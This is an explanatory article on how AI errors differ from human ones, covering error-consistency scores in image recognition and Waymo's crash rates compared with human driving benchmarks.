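# How the errors of AI systems differ from human errors in driving, translation and other perception tasks

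## What an error profile is and how two profiles are compared

AI systems now recognise objects in photographs, drive taxis, translate documents, transcribe speech and read mammograms. The usual way to compare such a system with a person is by accuracy, the share of cases that each gets right. But two observers can have equal accuracy and share no mistakes. If a person and a model each label 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, they may get the same 100 wrong or two completely different sets of 100.

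A model with 90% accuracy may fail on the same photographs as people or on different ones, and the difference matters to anyone who has to use it. If the mistakes coincide, people's sense of which photographs are hard also applies to the model, but the model adds little as a second opinion. If the mistakes fall on different photographs, the person and the model can each be used to catch the other's errors, but the model will also fail on some photographs that the person finds easy.

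### The parts of an error profile

An error profile describes how often a person or system errs, on which cases, in what ways and with what harm. Calculating how often errors occur means dividing their number by the exposure, which is the amount of activity over which they are counted, such as miles driven or words translated. Ten crashes in 10,000 miles would be a terrible record, but ten in 100 million miles would be an excellent one. Exposure figures are often missing. US rules require companies to report crashes of their automated cars but not the miles those cars drive. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only the robotaxi company Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't tell how often other companies' cars crash.

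Types of error vary with the task, but any detector can make false alarms and misses. A smoke alarm gives a false alarm when it sounds over burnt toast, and it makes a miss when it stays silent during a fire. Suppose two alarms each make ten errors in a decade. The first gives ten false alarms, while the second gives nine and misses one fire. Their totals are equal, but the second alarm is more dangerous. Making an alarm more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. A difference between two detectors may therefore reflect only their threshold settings, so a comparison needs both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate.

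An error profile also has to separate how harmful errors are from how often they occur. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), drawn up by a working group from universities, insurers and the industry, gives fifteen recommendations for judging the safety record of automated cars, including one on severity. Minor crashes are far more common than serious ones, so they yield statistics sooner, but their causes may differ from those of fatal crashes. A good record on minor crashes therefore supports a claim about serious ones only with further argument.

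The last part of an error profile is which cases the observer gets wrong. Error totals don't show this, and how closely two observers can be compared on it depends on whether they faced the same cases.

### When both observers see the same items

A researcher can give the same images or sentences to a person and a model and compare their mistakes one by one. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed error consistency, which has become the standard score for this comparison. The score uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. In most of the experiments they analysed, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair, and the models classified the same pictures.

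The starting point is observed agreement: the share of items that both observers get right or both get wrong. Alone, this number is nearly useless, because two accurate observers agree most of the time whatever they are doing. A person who is right on 90% of items and a model that is right on 95% cannot agree on fewer than 85% of them. So the next step is to work out how much agreement chance would produce. Call the two accuracies p₁ and p₂. If one observer's errors have no bearing on the other's, both are right with probability p₁p₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which gives

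expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond that level, as a fraction of the room left above it. The formula is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists and doctors had long used to check whether two raters agree:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 1 means the two observers err on exactly the same items. A kappa of 0 means their errors overlap as much as those of two unrelated observers would, and a negative kappa means they overlap less.

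Suppose a person classifies 1,000 images with 90% accuracy and a model classifies the same images with 95% accuracy, so the person makes 100 errors and the model makes 50. If their errors were independent, the expected agreement, meaning the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, would be 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.86. At these accuracies, kappa depends on how many images both get wrong.

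| Errors in common | Both right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 900 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 855 | 5 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 0 | 850 | 0 | 0.85 | −0.07 |

We would expect the model to err by chance on five of the 100 images that the person got wrong, because it errs on 5% of all images. Accuracy is the same in every row.

Other ways of calculating kappa help show what it measures. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group shapes, rewrites kappa as twice the covariance between the model's correctness and the person's, divided by one minus the expected agreement. Written this way, kappa measures whether the model tends to succeed on the items where people succeed, with average accuracy taken out. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models with people on questions about pictures, uses simulation to estimate chance disagreement. For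 each model, the researchers generate 100 imaginary responders with the model's exact accuracy and randomly placed errors, then divide the real disagreement by the simulated disagreement. The ratio is close to 1 − kappa.

In the table, kappa is only 0.64 even when the person also makes every one of the model's errors. This is because the person makes 50 further errors that the model does not, and some disagreement is unavoidable when accuracies are unequal. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows how far this limits the score. If the model's accuracy rises to 99% and all ten of its remaining errors are among the person's 100, kappa cannot exceed 0.17. If the model makes no errors, kappa is 0 however many the person makes, unless the person also makes none, in which case the formula divides zero by zero. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral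 Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that as strong models' accuracy on unusual images nears 100%, their error consistency with people has to approach 0. A low kappa is therefore weak evidence that a very accurate model sees differently from people, since the model may only be more accurate.

Klein and colleagues also offer a more intuitive reading of kappa. Suppose that the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of the images and answers independently on the rest. Kappa equals that fraction if the two accuracies are equal, and otherwise it is the fraction multiplied by a correction for the mismatch. The 0.64 in the table fits a model that copies the person on half of the images and is always right on the others, so kappa is higher than the copying rate of 0.5. The correction disappears when people get half of the images right, so Klein and colleagues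 recommend using test images that are hard enough for this to happen.

They also found that the score is noisy. In the example, one more shared error raises kappa by about 0.014, but with 100 images instead of 1,000 and the same accuracies, it would raise kappa by 0.14. Even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2, which is wider than many of the reported differences between models.

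A kappa score between a person and a model can be interpreted only alongside the human-to-human score on the same pictures, because people do not match each other perfectly either. *More Accurate, Less Human* reports scores from 0.15 to 0.81 for pairs of human observers. Kappa measures only whether two observers make errors on the same pictures, so other measures are needed for the type of error and the harm it causes. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a model mistakes the same cat for a lorry, kappa counts this as agreement.

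A high kappa does not prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary for a similar strategy but not sufficient. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, two computer procedures for sorting a list that take different steps but always produce the same output. If two observers make unrelated errors on items hard enough for both to fail sometimes, they very probably work differently.

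### When the cases differ

Road crashes cannot be matched in this way. A driverless taxi and a human driver may use the same junction on the same day, but they meet different traffic there, and nobody keeps a list of the situations that each handled safely. Researchers can therefore compare only crash rates per million miles, overall and by type, such as front-to-rear crashes, in which the front of one vehicle hits the back of another.

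Waymo's *Replaying Real Life* (2021) is the one partial exception. It reconstructs 72 fatal crashes from the part of Arizona where Waymo's cars operated and simulates Waymo's software in place of each vehicle involved. In this test of its own product, Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash or made it less severe, except when another vehicle struck it from behind. The study matches cases one by one, but only cases that ended in a death. It leaves out the situations that human drivers handled without trouble, which is where a failure peculiar to the machine would show up, so it cannot yield a measure like kappa.

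A comparison of crash rates needs a human benchmark, which is the crash rate expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same places. Invented figures show why the places matter. Suppose people crash four times per million miles on city streets and once per million on freeways, and drive equal distances on each, so that they average 2.5 crashes per million miles. A driverless fleet has 30 crashes over nine million miles of city streets and one million miles of freeway. The fleet looks worse than people if the benchmark is the human average, which predicts 25 crashes over ten million miles. But people driving the fleet's mix of roads would have had 37 crashes, so the fleet looks better by that benchmark.

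The effect is large in real data too. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes a driverless service in San Francisco that went from early testing to commercial operation across the county. During testing, the cars kept to areas with a crash rate below the county's average. Afterwards they drove more in dense districts, where the estimated human benchmark was over 30% above the county figure. All five researchers work for Waymo, which has an interest in benchmarks that reflect how hard its routes are, but the same principle would count against a company whose fleet kept to quiet suburbs.

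Differences in reporting distort crash comparisons as much as differences in geography. According to IIHS, around half of human drivers' crashes go unreported to the police, as do a third of those that injure someone. Companies running automated cars report nearly everything, and until US rules changed in 2025 they had to report even a car scraping its underside as it entered a parking lot. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 public-road crashes of cars under automated control and judged that an ordinary driver would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. A raw comparison would have counted all 736 against police records that omit around half of human drivers' crashes.

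A subtler mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. Scanlon and colleagues note in the checklist that in US national data the crashed-vehicle rate is 1.8 times the crash rate. A study that compares a fleet's record with the human crash rate therefore makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

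Once the roads, reporting and units match, crash rates by type give some indication of where the errors fall. A type of crash that makes up an unusually large share of a fleet's total may point to a limit in the system. Rates are a coarser tool than kappa, though, because two drivers with the same rate of front-to-rear crashes may have them for unrelated reasons, and no rate can show whether one driver would have avoided the other's crashes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks studies that adjust for exposure above plain incident reports as comparative evidence, but adds that they are only as valid as the benchmark they use.

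### From input to output in three kinds of system

An image classifier takes the colour values of an image's pixels and calculates a probability for each category it has. Geirhos and colleagues tested convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over the image in a series of layers. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones respond to larger patterns, and the last layer produces the probabilities. The category with the highest probability is the answer. The tested models had 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many of these categories were as narrow as a single breed of dog, so the researchers averaged the probabilities of all the breeds to get one for "dog". Training adjusts the filters until the answers fit the labels. The model can rely on any pattern in the pixels that predicts the label, whether or not a person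 would notice it. A basic classifier must choose from its list of categories even when the picture shows something that is not on it.

A driverless car works in stages: sensing, prediction and planning. Lidar measures depth and shape by timing the return of laser pulses, and cameras detect colour, such as that of a traffic light. Radar is especially useful in bad weather and for tracking moving objects, according to Waymo (2021). The company's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radars (Waymo, 2024), and was due to begin driving without a human in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a large neural network in which one part combines sensor readings over time into objects, and another, a model that handles both images and language, interprets scenes that need more reasoning. A third part takes in the results.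 Its outputs include predictions of what other road users will do and actions for the car (Tsui, *ML at Waymo*, 2026). Planning sets the car's path, speed, lane and steering.

An error can occur at any of these stages, and errors at different stages can lead to the same collision. The car may fail to detect a cyclist, detect the cyclist but misjudge where they are heading, or predict the movement correctly but choose a poor response.

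A translation model processes a sentence as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a list of numbers. The network's layers adjust each token's numbers based on the other tokens, so "bank" has different numbers near "river" than near "loan". The model then generates the translation one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the original sentence and the translation so far, and selects a likely one. It stops when it produces an end marker. Dedicated translation systems learn these probabilities from texts paired with human translations, while general-purpose chatbots learn them mostly from ordinary text in many languages. Neither basic design includes a separate step that checks the finished sentence against the original, so a translation can read smoothly even where its meaning is wrong.

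### SAE Levels 2 and 4

Cars add a complication because a person may share the driving. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International, grades automation from Level 0, which has none, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere.

At Level 2 the system steers, brakes and accelerates continuously, but the human is still the driver and must watch the road throughout. Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise are examples. At Level 4 the system does all of the driving within set limits, typically a service area, and the people in the car are passengers. Waymo's taxis are Level 4. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, says that consumers cannot buy such a car at present. (Level 3, which is rare, lets the driver stop supervising but requires them to take over when the system asks.)

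The level applies to the feature in use, not to the vehicle, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 on the driver's own street. It also describes what the driver and the system are supposed to do, not what they actually do. Someone who stops watching the road with a Level 2 feature engaged is still the driver, but is failing to do what the driver should.

A crash at Level 2 is therefore a joint failure, in which the system made an error and the person did not correct it. The person may have failed to do so because, as IIHS warns, supervising a machine is monotonous and many drivers trust it too much. The machine's own error profile appears only in rider-only miles, which are driven with no human behind the wheel. Even a robotaxi company's records include both supervised and driverless crashes. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS judged serious enough for a police report,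 64 happened in driverless operation and 25 while a person was supervising.

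## Object recognition: which images defeat models and which defeat people

Researchers can show the same photograph to a person and a network, whereas they cannot match road crashes case by case. In the first experiments to use error consistency, in 2020, networks shared few mistakes with people but many with each other. Models have since become more accurate than people on most of these tests. Their mistakes have also become more like people's on some kinds of image, but a model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how humanlike its mistakes are.

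### Sixteen networks, then fifty-two

In the 2020 study that introduced error consistency, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen networks on four sets of images: ordinary ImageNet photographs; line drawings, which keep only an object's edges; silhouettes, which fill its outline with black; and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. A cue-conflict image might show the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, and "cat" would count as the correct answer. Ten people classified 1,280 cue-conflict images, 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes, while two people classified the photographs. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, ranged from the 2012 AlexNet to a design with 201 layers.

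The altered images were needed because people and networks were both right on about 96% of the ordinary photographs, which left few errors to compare.

On the cue-conflict images, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.33, while ResNet-50, a widely used network, averaged 0.07 with people. Networks agreed with each other much more than people agreed with each other. ResNet-50 scored 0.71 with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, and CORnet-S was no closer to people than ResNet-50 was. The highest score for any pair of networks was 0.79, on the line drawings, between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer one. Eight years of progress had not brought networks closer to people, since AlexNet's kappa with people on the cue-conflict images was 0.08.

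These figures exaggerate the gap, because unequal accuracies limit how high kappa can be. On average, people gave the correct shape for 78% of the cue-conflict images, and ResNet-50 did so for 18%. At those accuracies kappa cannot exceed about 0.12, even if the person is right on every image that the network gets right, so a score of 0.07 is more than half the maximum. When both members of a pair were people, or both were networks, their accuracies were similar, so their kappa could be much higher. A fairer test would compare people with models that are about as accurate as they are.

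*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 kinds of altered image, including sketches, rotated pictures and pictures with added noise. Some of the models had learned from hundreds of millions of images, compared with 1.3 million in ImageNet's standard training set. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the 17 kinds.

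More accurate models made more human-like errors only on some kinds of image. On twelve kinds, better models had no higher kappa with people than worse ones. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), a model's accuracy predicted its kappa almost perfectly. On sketches, a few models were the first whose errors were more like people's than like those of other networks. One was CLIP, which had learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web. However, people were still more accurate than the models on these five kinds of image, so part of the rise in kappa may have occurred because the maximum possible kappa increases as the models' accuracy approaches people's.

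In 2025, Klein and colleagues calculated the missing confidence intervals for these data. They recalculated every score 10,000 times, each time using images drawn at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. People remained more consistent with each other than any model was with people. The ranking of the models was much less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. The same problem affects Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain, which uses the 2021 data. A version of CLIP came first on error consistency, but any of the top ten could have been second. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per comparison and an accuracy of around 75%, a standard that few experiments in this field meet.

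### More accurate than people, but wrong on different pictures

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of models that are more accurate than people and still make different errors. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. Online workers had labelled each picture three times, with many mistakes. The researchers trained thirteen models on these labels, using methods designed to tolerate such mistakes, and tested them on 10,000 other pictures. The models were 84.5% to 90% accurate, compared with 82% to 83% for the three sets of human labels.

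Liu and colleagues compared the wrong answers themselves, which kappa does not measure. Models very often gave the same wrong answer as other models. People gave the same wrong answer as each other less often, and models and people matched least often, even though the models had learned from people's labels.

To test whether the models agreed because they shared training labels or a network design, the researchers trained each model on a different annotator's labels and, in a separate test, gave the models different designs. The models still resembled each other more than they resembled people. On samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, models trained on different annotators' labels matched people 46% to 49% of the time (about what unrelated answers would give) and other models at least 59% of the time.

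The researchers then sorted the pictures by difficulty, first using the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave to its own answer. As confidence rose, the models' accuracy rose in step, but people's accuracy rose only about a tenth as fast. People were less accurate than the models overall, but more accurate on the pictures where the models were least confident. Next, the researchers sorted the pictures by how long people had taken to label them and by how much people had disagreed about them. By these measures, both people and models did worse on the harder pictures. In this collection, models tend to do badly on the pictures that are hard for people, and also on many that give people little extra trouble.

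That asymmetry suggests a simple way to combine the model's and the person's answers. Liu and colleagues kept the model's answer when its confidence was above 0.6 and otherwise used the person's. They also calculated an upper limit, which is the accuracy if the right answer were chosen whenever either the model or the person had it. The table shows both results for a model trained in the standard way, which was 85.0% accurate alone.

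| Partner for the model | Partner's accuracy alone | Accuracy with the confidence rule | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 81.9% | 90.1% | 95.8% |
| Majority vote of three people | 91.0% | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| Best available second model | up to 90.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

One person helped more than the best second model, even though the person was the least accurate partner. The second model made many of the same mistakes as the first, so it could correct fewer of them. The gain from the confidence rule may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold of 0.6 by comparing results on the test pictures. The study also covers only ten categories, and models trained on correct labels do much better on CIFAR-10 than these did.

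### Why networks fail on images that people find easy

Texture is the best-documented cause. A convolutional network's early filters each cover a small patch of the image. Fur or scales repeat across an animal's body, so many patches contain the same evidence, whereas recognising a shape requires combining edges that are far apart. If texture is enough to tell the training categories apart, training doesn't push the network towards using shape. Researchers can test which one a network relies on with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. People mostly chose the shape category, while a standard network did so in only 21% of the cases where it chose either of the two.

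Geirhos and colleagues tested whether reliance on texture affects which errors a network makes by studying networks trained partly or wholly on photographs repainted in the style of paintings. The repainting kept each object's shape but made its texture useless as a clue. In the most affected network, the share of shape choices rose from 21% to 81%, and kappa with people rose from 0.07 to 0.20. Reliance on texture therefore seems to explain part of the gap, although the retrained network also gave more correct answers on these images, which raises the maximum possible kappa.

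Texture is one example of a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't define the object. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a network can do well by detecting grass, but this fails when the cow is on a beach. Shortcuts might also explain why such different networks make the same mistakes, if they all learned the same shortcuts from the same photographs.

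In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues drew two predictions from this idea. First, two networks of the same design trained on very different collections should agree less than two networks of different designs trained on the same collection. Second, ResNet-50 should agree more with a very flexible network, which can use the same shortcuts, than with one whose design confines it to tiny patches of the image. They found evidence for both. The idea would also explain why changing the annotator made so little difference to Liu and colleagues' models, since the collection of photographs stayed the same.

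Networks are also sensitive to changes that people would not notice. A network's output is a function of the pixels, so an attacker can calculate which tiny adjustments will most reduce the probability of the right answer. The result, called an adversarial image, looks unchanged to a person, but the network labels it incorrectly. An adversarial image made for one network often fools others too, as one would expect if they share shortcuts.

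The usual defence against adversarial images is to include them in the training. Geirhos and colleagues tested five versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of this training. Versions with more of it relied more on shape, as people do, but coped worse with ordinary image damage such as random noise. Turning the picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

Larger changes to an image defeat networks mainly when they are rare in the training data. The standard test ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and similar flaws to photographs, and older networks did badly on it. Newer models do well, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the web images used to train them already contain plenty of blur and noise. They designed six distortions that hardly ever occur online. One replaces every small tile of the photograph with an unrelated picture of a similar colour, so an observer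 can see the object only by ignoring what the tiles show. Average accuracy across the 58 models tested was much lower than on ImageNet-C, and the models differed widely. Yet the best models matched or beat the best of 19 people, who saw each image for two and a half seconds. The old finding that strange distortions defeat networks but not people no longer holds for the best models.

Networks should also do worse on rare categories, because they have fewer examples to learn from. The experiments described here don't test this, since they use only common categories such as dog, chair and boat.

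### What defeats people

The choice of categories also hides one of people's main weaknesses. ImageNet has separate categories for the Norfolk terrier and the Norwich terrier, which most people cannot tell apart, so a network trained on labelled examples of both has a large advantage. Merging all the breeds into "dog", as Geirhos and colleagues did, removes the questions on which people would do worst. This is reasonable for a study of how people and networks see, because not knowing the names of breeds is a gap in knowledge rather than a failure of vision. But people would compare less well with models on the full list of 1,000 categories.

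People also need time to do well. *HumanVQA* tested this with 960 questions about pictures, each with two possible answers. When people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they got 67% right, where guessing would give 50%. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81% right. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, but just 6 beat those who had read the question first and taken their time. In the experiments of 2020 and 2021, people usually saw each image for a fifth of a second, so those results compare models with people who had only a glimpse. Geirhos and colleagues chose this limit because they wanted to compare networks with the first rapid stage of human vision.

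Models do not reproduce the effect of a brief glimpse on human accuracy. *HumanVQA* asked 12 models to predict how a person would answer after seeing the picture for 80 milliseconds, and also in the easier conditions. Each model's accuracy changed by at most 3 percentage points across these instructions, compared with 14 for people under the real conditions.

People miss small details even when they have time to look. In *HumanVQA*, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 of the questions that most people got wrong with unlimited viewing time. For the strongest models, about three-quarters of those correct answers came from three collections that make up 30% of the total. Two of the three contain small targets in large images. On one of these, V\*, people scored 61% at best, although its creators had reported a human score of 99%. The participants could not zoom in, so the details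 may have been too small to see on the screen. That limit comes from the display as much as from human eyesight, but someone checking a model's output on an ordinary screen would face it too.

Lastly, people make slips. In Liu and colleagues' data, individual online workers were wrong about 18% of the time, but a majority vote of three was wrong only 9% of the time. Voting would have helped little if all the errors had come from pictures that anyone would find ambiguous, because the three workers would have failed together. Many of the errors must have been the workers' own mistakes, whether through haste, boredom or a misplaced click.

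Part of the difference between the people and the models in that study is probably due to care rather than perception, since nothing would make a model repeat a person's random slip. Random slips may also explain how the models outperformed the people whose labels they learned from, because such slips tend to cancel out over 40,000 training pictures. However, slips cannot explain all the results, because people still did better than the models on the pictures where the models were least confident.

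### Do better models now make more human errors?

There are good reasons to think the gap might close. In the 2021 study, training on more images did more than changing the network's design to bring a model's errors closer to people's. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) then reported a new record for matching human errors on the same 17 kinds of image.

Imagen, a system built to generate pictures from text, made errors that were more human-like than those of any earlier model, although it was never trained as a classifier. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* still found a substantial gap between Imagen and people.

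The size of CLIP's training set alone does not explain its success. Noisy Student learned from 300 million images, close to CLIP's 400 million, and was more accurate than people overall, but its errors were unlike theirs. Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether CLIP's success came from better labels. They used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but it performed no better on altered images than an ordinary ResNet-50.

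*More Accurate, Less Human* provides the most direct recent evidence. It tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes from the early experiments, including commercial vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the ten human observers, but only four of those 34 had a kappa with people at least as high as the average kappa between two people. The table gives some examples.

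| Observer | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.3% | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.32 |
| DeiT-T (a small image classifier) | 71.3% | 0.22 |

DeiT-T provides the fair test that the 2020 experiment lacked, because it is almost exactly as accurate as people and its accuracy therefore puts no ceiling on its kappa. Its kappa is still less than half the human figure. The ceiling doesn't explain Claude Sonnet 5's score either, since a model with its accuracy could reach a kappa of about 0.7 with a typical observer. Across all 45 models, the correlation between the accuracy ranking and the kappa ranking was 0.38. Error overlap has therefore risen only loosely with accuracy, and a newer model is not always closer to people than its predecessor.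 With just 80 images, the order of individual models is uncertain. The models were also compared with people who saw each silhouette for only a fifth of a second.

The gap remains with more varied pictures and unlimited viewing. In *HumanVQA*, the highest kappa between a model and the majority answer of a group of people was about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one person and the majority of the others. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 81% for people, and a difference that large limits how high its kappa can be. The strongest models' errors overlapped most with those of people who had taken their time, and by more than accuracy alone would predict. These models also seldom failed together on questions that people could answer. Of 518 questions that people answered correctly with unlimited viewing, only two were missed by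 nine or more of the eleven strongest models. This is a marked change from the networks of 2020, although the questions are too different from the early image tests for a direct comparison.

Current models as a group still do poorly on some images. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether a model can combine scattered local cues into a whole figure. On the same 60 items, GPT-5.5 recognised 18% of the figures and two other recent models 28% and 30%, while two people averaged 67%. Two people are a very small sample, and people did not do better on all twelve of the benchmark's kinds of task. On one kind, the best model scored 88% and people 71%, while on another the best model scored 18% and people 89%.

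The kinds of mistake have changed as well. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares a decade of systems that describe scenes in words. Older systems often recognised the important objects but left them out of the description. Recent models seldom do this, but they still sometimes misidentify objects. An older system mistook a doorway for a mirror, and a version of Gemini mistook a lamp for a second gun. Each counts as one recognition error, but Gemini's could matter far more to someone relying on the description.

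One proposal for making models' errors more human-like is to train them on people's judgements of similarity, such as which of three objects is the odd one out. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, the best model chose the same object as most people 56% of the time, whereas the majority choice is the same 86% of the time when people are asked again. But correlations between model rankings on the study's four tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62, so a model that groups objects as people do may still misread silhouettes that people recognise.

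Network design may also affect which parts of a picture a model weights most. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four captioning models on identical data and compared the parts of each picture that the models weighted most with where 49 people looked. For models that wrote their captions with an older kind of network, agreement with people was 81% to 89% of the agreement between two people. For those that used a transformer, the design behind today's language models, it was only 47% to 74%. The result suggests that more data is not the only way to bring models closer to people, although a model that weights the same places may still make different mistakes.

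## How driverless cars' crashes differ from human drivers' crashes

Almost all of the usable evidence on how driverless cars crash concerns Waymo. Its cars crash much less often than human drivers do, but the reduction varies by type of crash. They almost never have injury crashes at intersections, but they still have front-to-rear crashes half as often as human drivers, and these make up nearly half of their total.

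### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its public safety page, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 182 crashes in total, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 expected at the human rate. A crash counts if it injures anyone, regardless of who caused it.

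Waymo's cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. Waymo could have had only three by chance even if its true average over that distance were nearly nine, but nine would still be about 85% below the human figure. The count could also rise, because Waymo takes injury severity from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" until it obtains the report. Waymo does not give a separate rate for deaths because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

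The method comes from a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They began with police records of human crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates, and kept only the data for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's cars use. They then took Waymo's crashes from the reports the company must file with NHTSA and sorted both sets of crashes into eleven types. The benchmark on Waymo's public page also gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

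Kusano and colleagues analyzed 56.7 million miles of driverless driving up to January 2025. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The figure is still 96% with almost five times as many miles. No type of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers.

The main independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by IIHS, which US insurers fund. It covers crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. It counts only the 22% of crashes that, based on the companies' descriptions, an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. By this count, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. IIHS also found that they had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 79%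 for its first 56.7 million miles.

The agreement is reassuring because the two teams treated the human data differently. However, both relied on Waymo's mileage data and its reports of its own crashes.

### Which crashes disappeared

The table shows Waymo's injury crashes through June 2026 by type. A lateral crash is a sideways collision between vehicles, such as when one changes lanes into another. A secondary crash follows from an earlier one, such as when a car spins away from an impact and hits a third vehicle. The row for head-on and backing crashes shows the totals minus all the other types, so it is less exact.

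| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Change | Share of human total | Share of Waymo's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% | 39% | 8% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% | 17% | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | 9% | 4% |
| Single-vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% | 7% | 1% |
| Lateral | 68 | 12 | −82% | 7% | 7% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | 6% | 5% |
| Secondary | 55 | 23 | −59% | 5% | 13% |
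| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% | 4% | 4% |
| Head-on and backing | 34 | 15 | about −56% | 3% | 8% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | −85% | 2% | 2% |
| Total | about 1,023 | about 182 | −82% | | |

Intersection crashes account for 389 of the 841 crashes avoided, or 46%. If every type of crash had fallen by the same 82%, Waymo would have had about 30 front-to-rear crashes instead of 88.

Front-to-rear, secondary and head-on crashes fell least. In these crashes, a careful driver can easily be the victim of somebody else's mistake and has little chance to get out of the way. Crashes severe enough to set off an airbag follow the same pattern. Single-vehicle crashes of this kind fell from an expected 54 to none and intersection crashes from 241 to 12, but front-to-rear crashes fell only from 57 to 34. Head-on crashes fell from 13 to 9, a difference small enough to be chance.

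The eleven types come from databases of human crashes, so the table has no separate row for failures that only a machine would make. If such failures often injured people, they would probably raise the count in one of the rows or in the "all others" category, but no row exceeds its benchmark. The table also leaves out failures that don't cause a crash, such as a car blocking an ambulance without touching anything.

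A type of crash can make up a larger share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' and still happen less often per mile. Front-to-rear crashes made up 48% of Waymo's crashes and 17% of human drivers', but Waymo's cars had half as many of them per mile. In early tests of automated cars in California, most crashes likewise involved another vehicle hitting the automated car from behind. That could mean that people hit these cars unusually often, or only that the cars seldom crashed in other ways.

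The same confusion affects the best-known result that seems to contradict Waymo's figures. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024), Abdel-Aty and Ding compared about 2,100 crashes of cars with automated driving or driver assistance with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven cars. They concluded that the automated cars were less likely to crash in most situations, but about twice as likely to crash when turning and about five times as likely at dawn or dusk.

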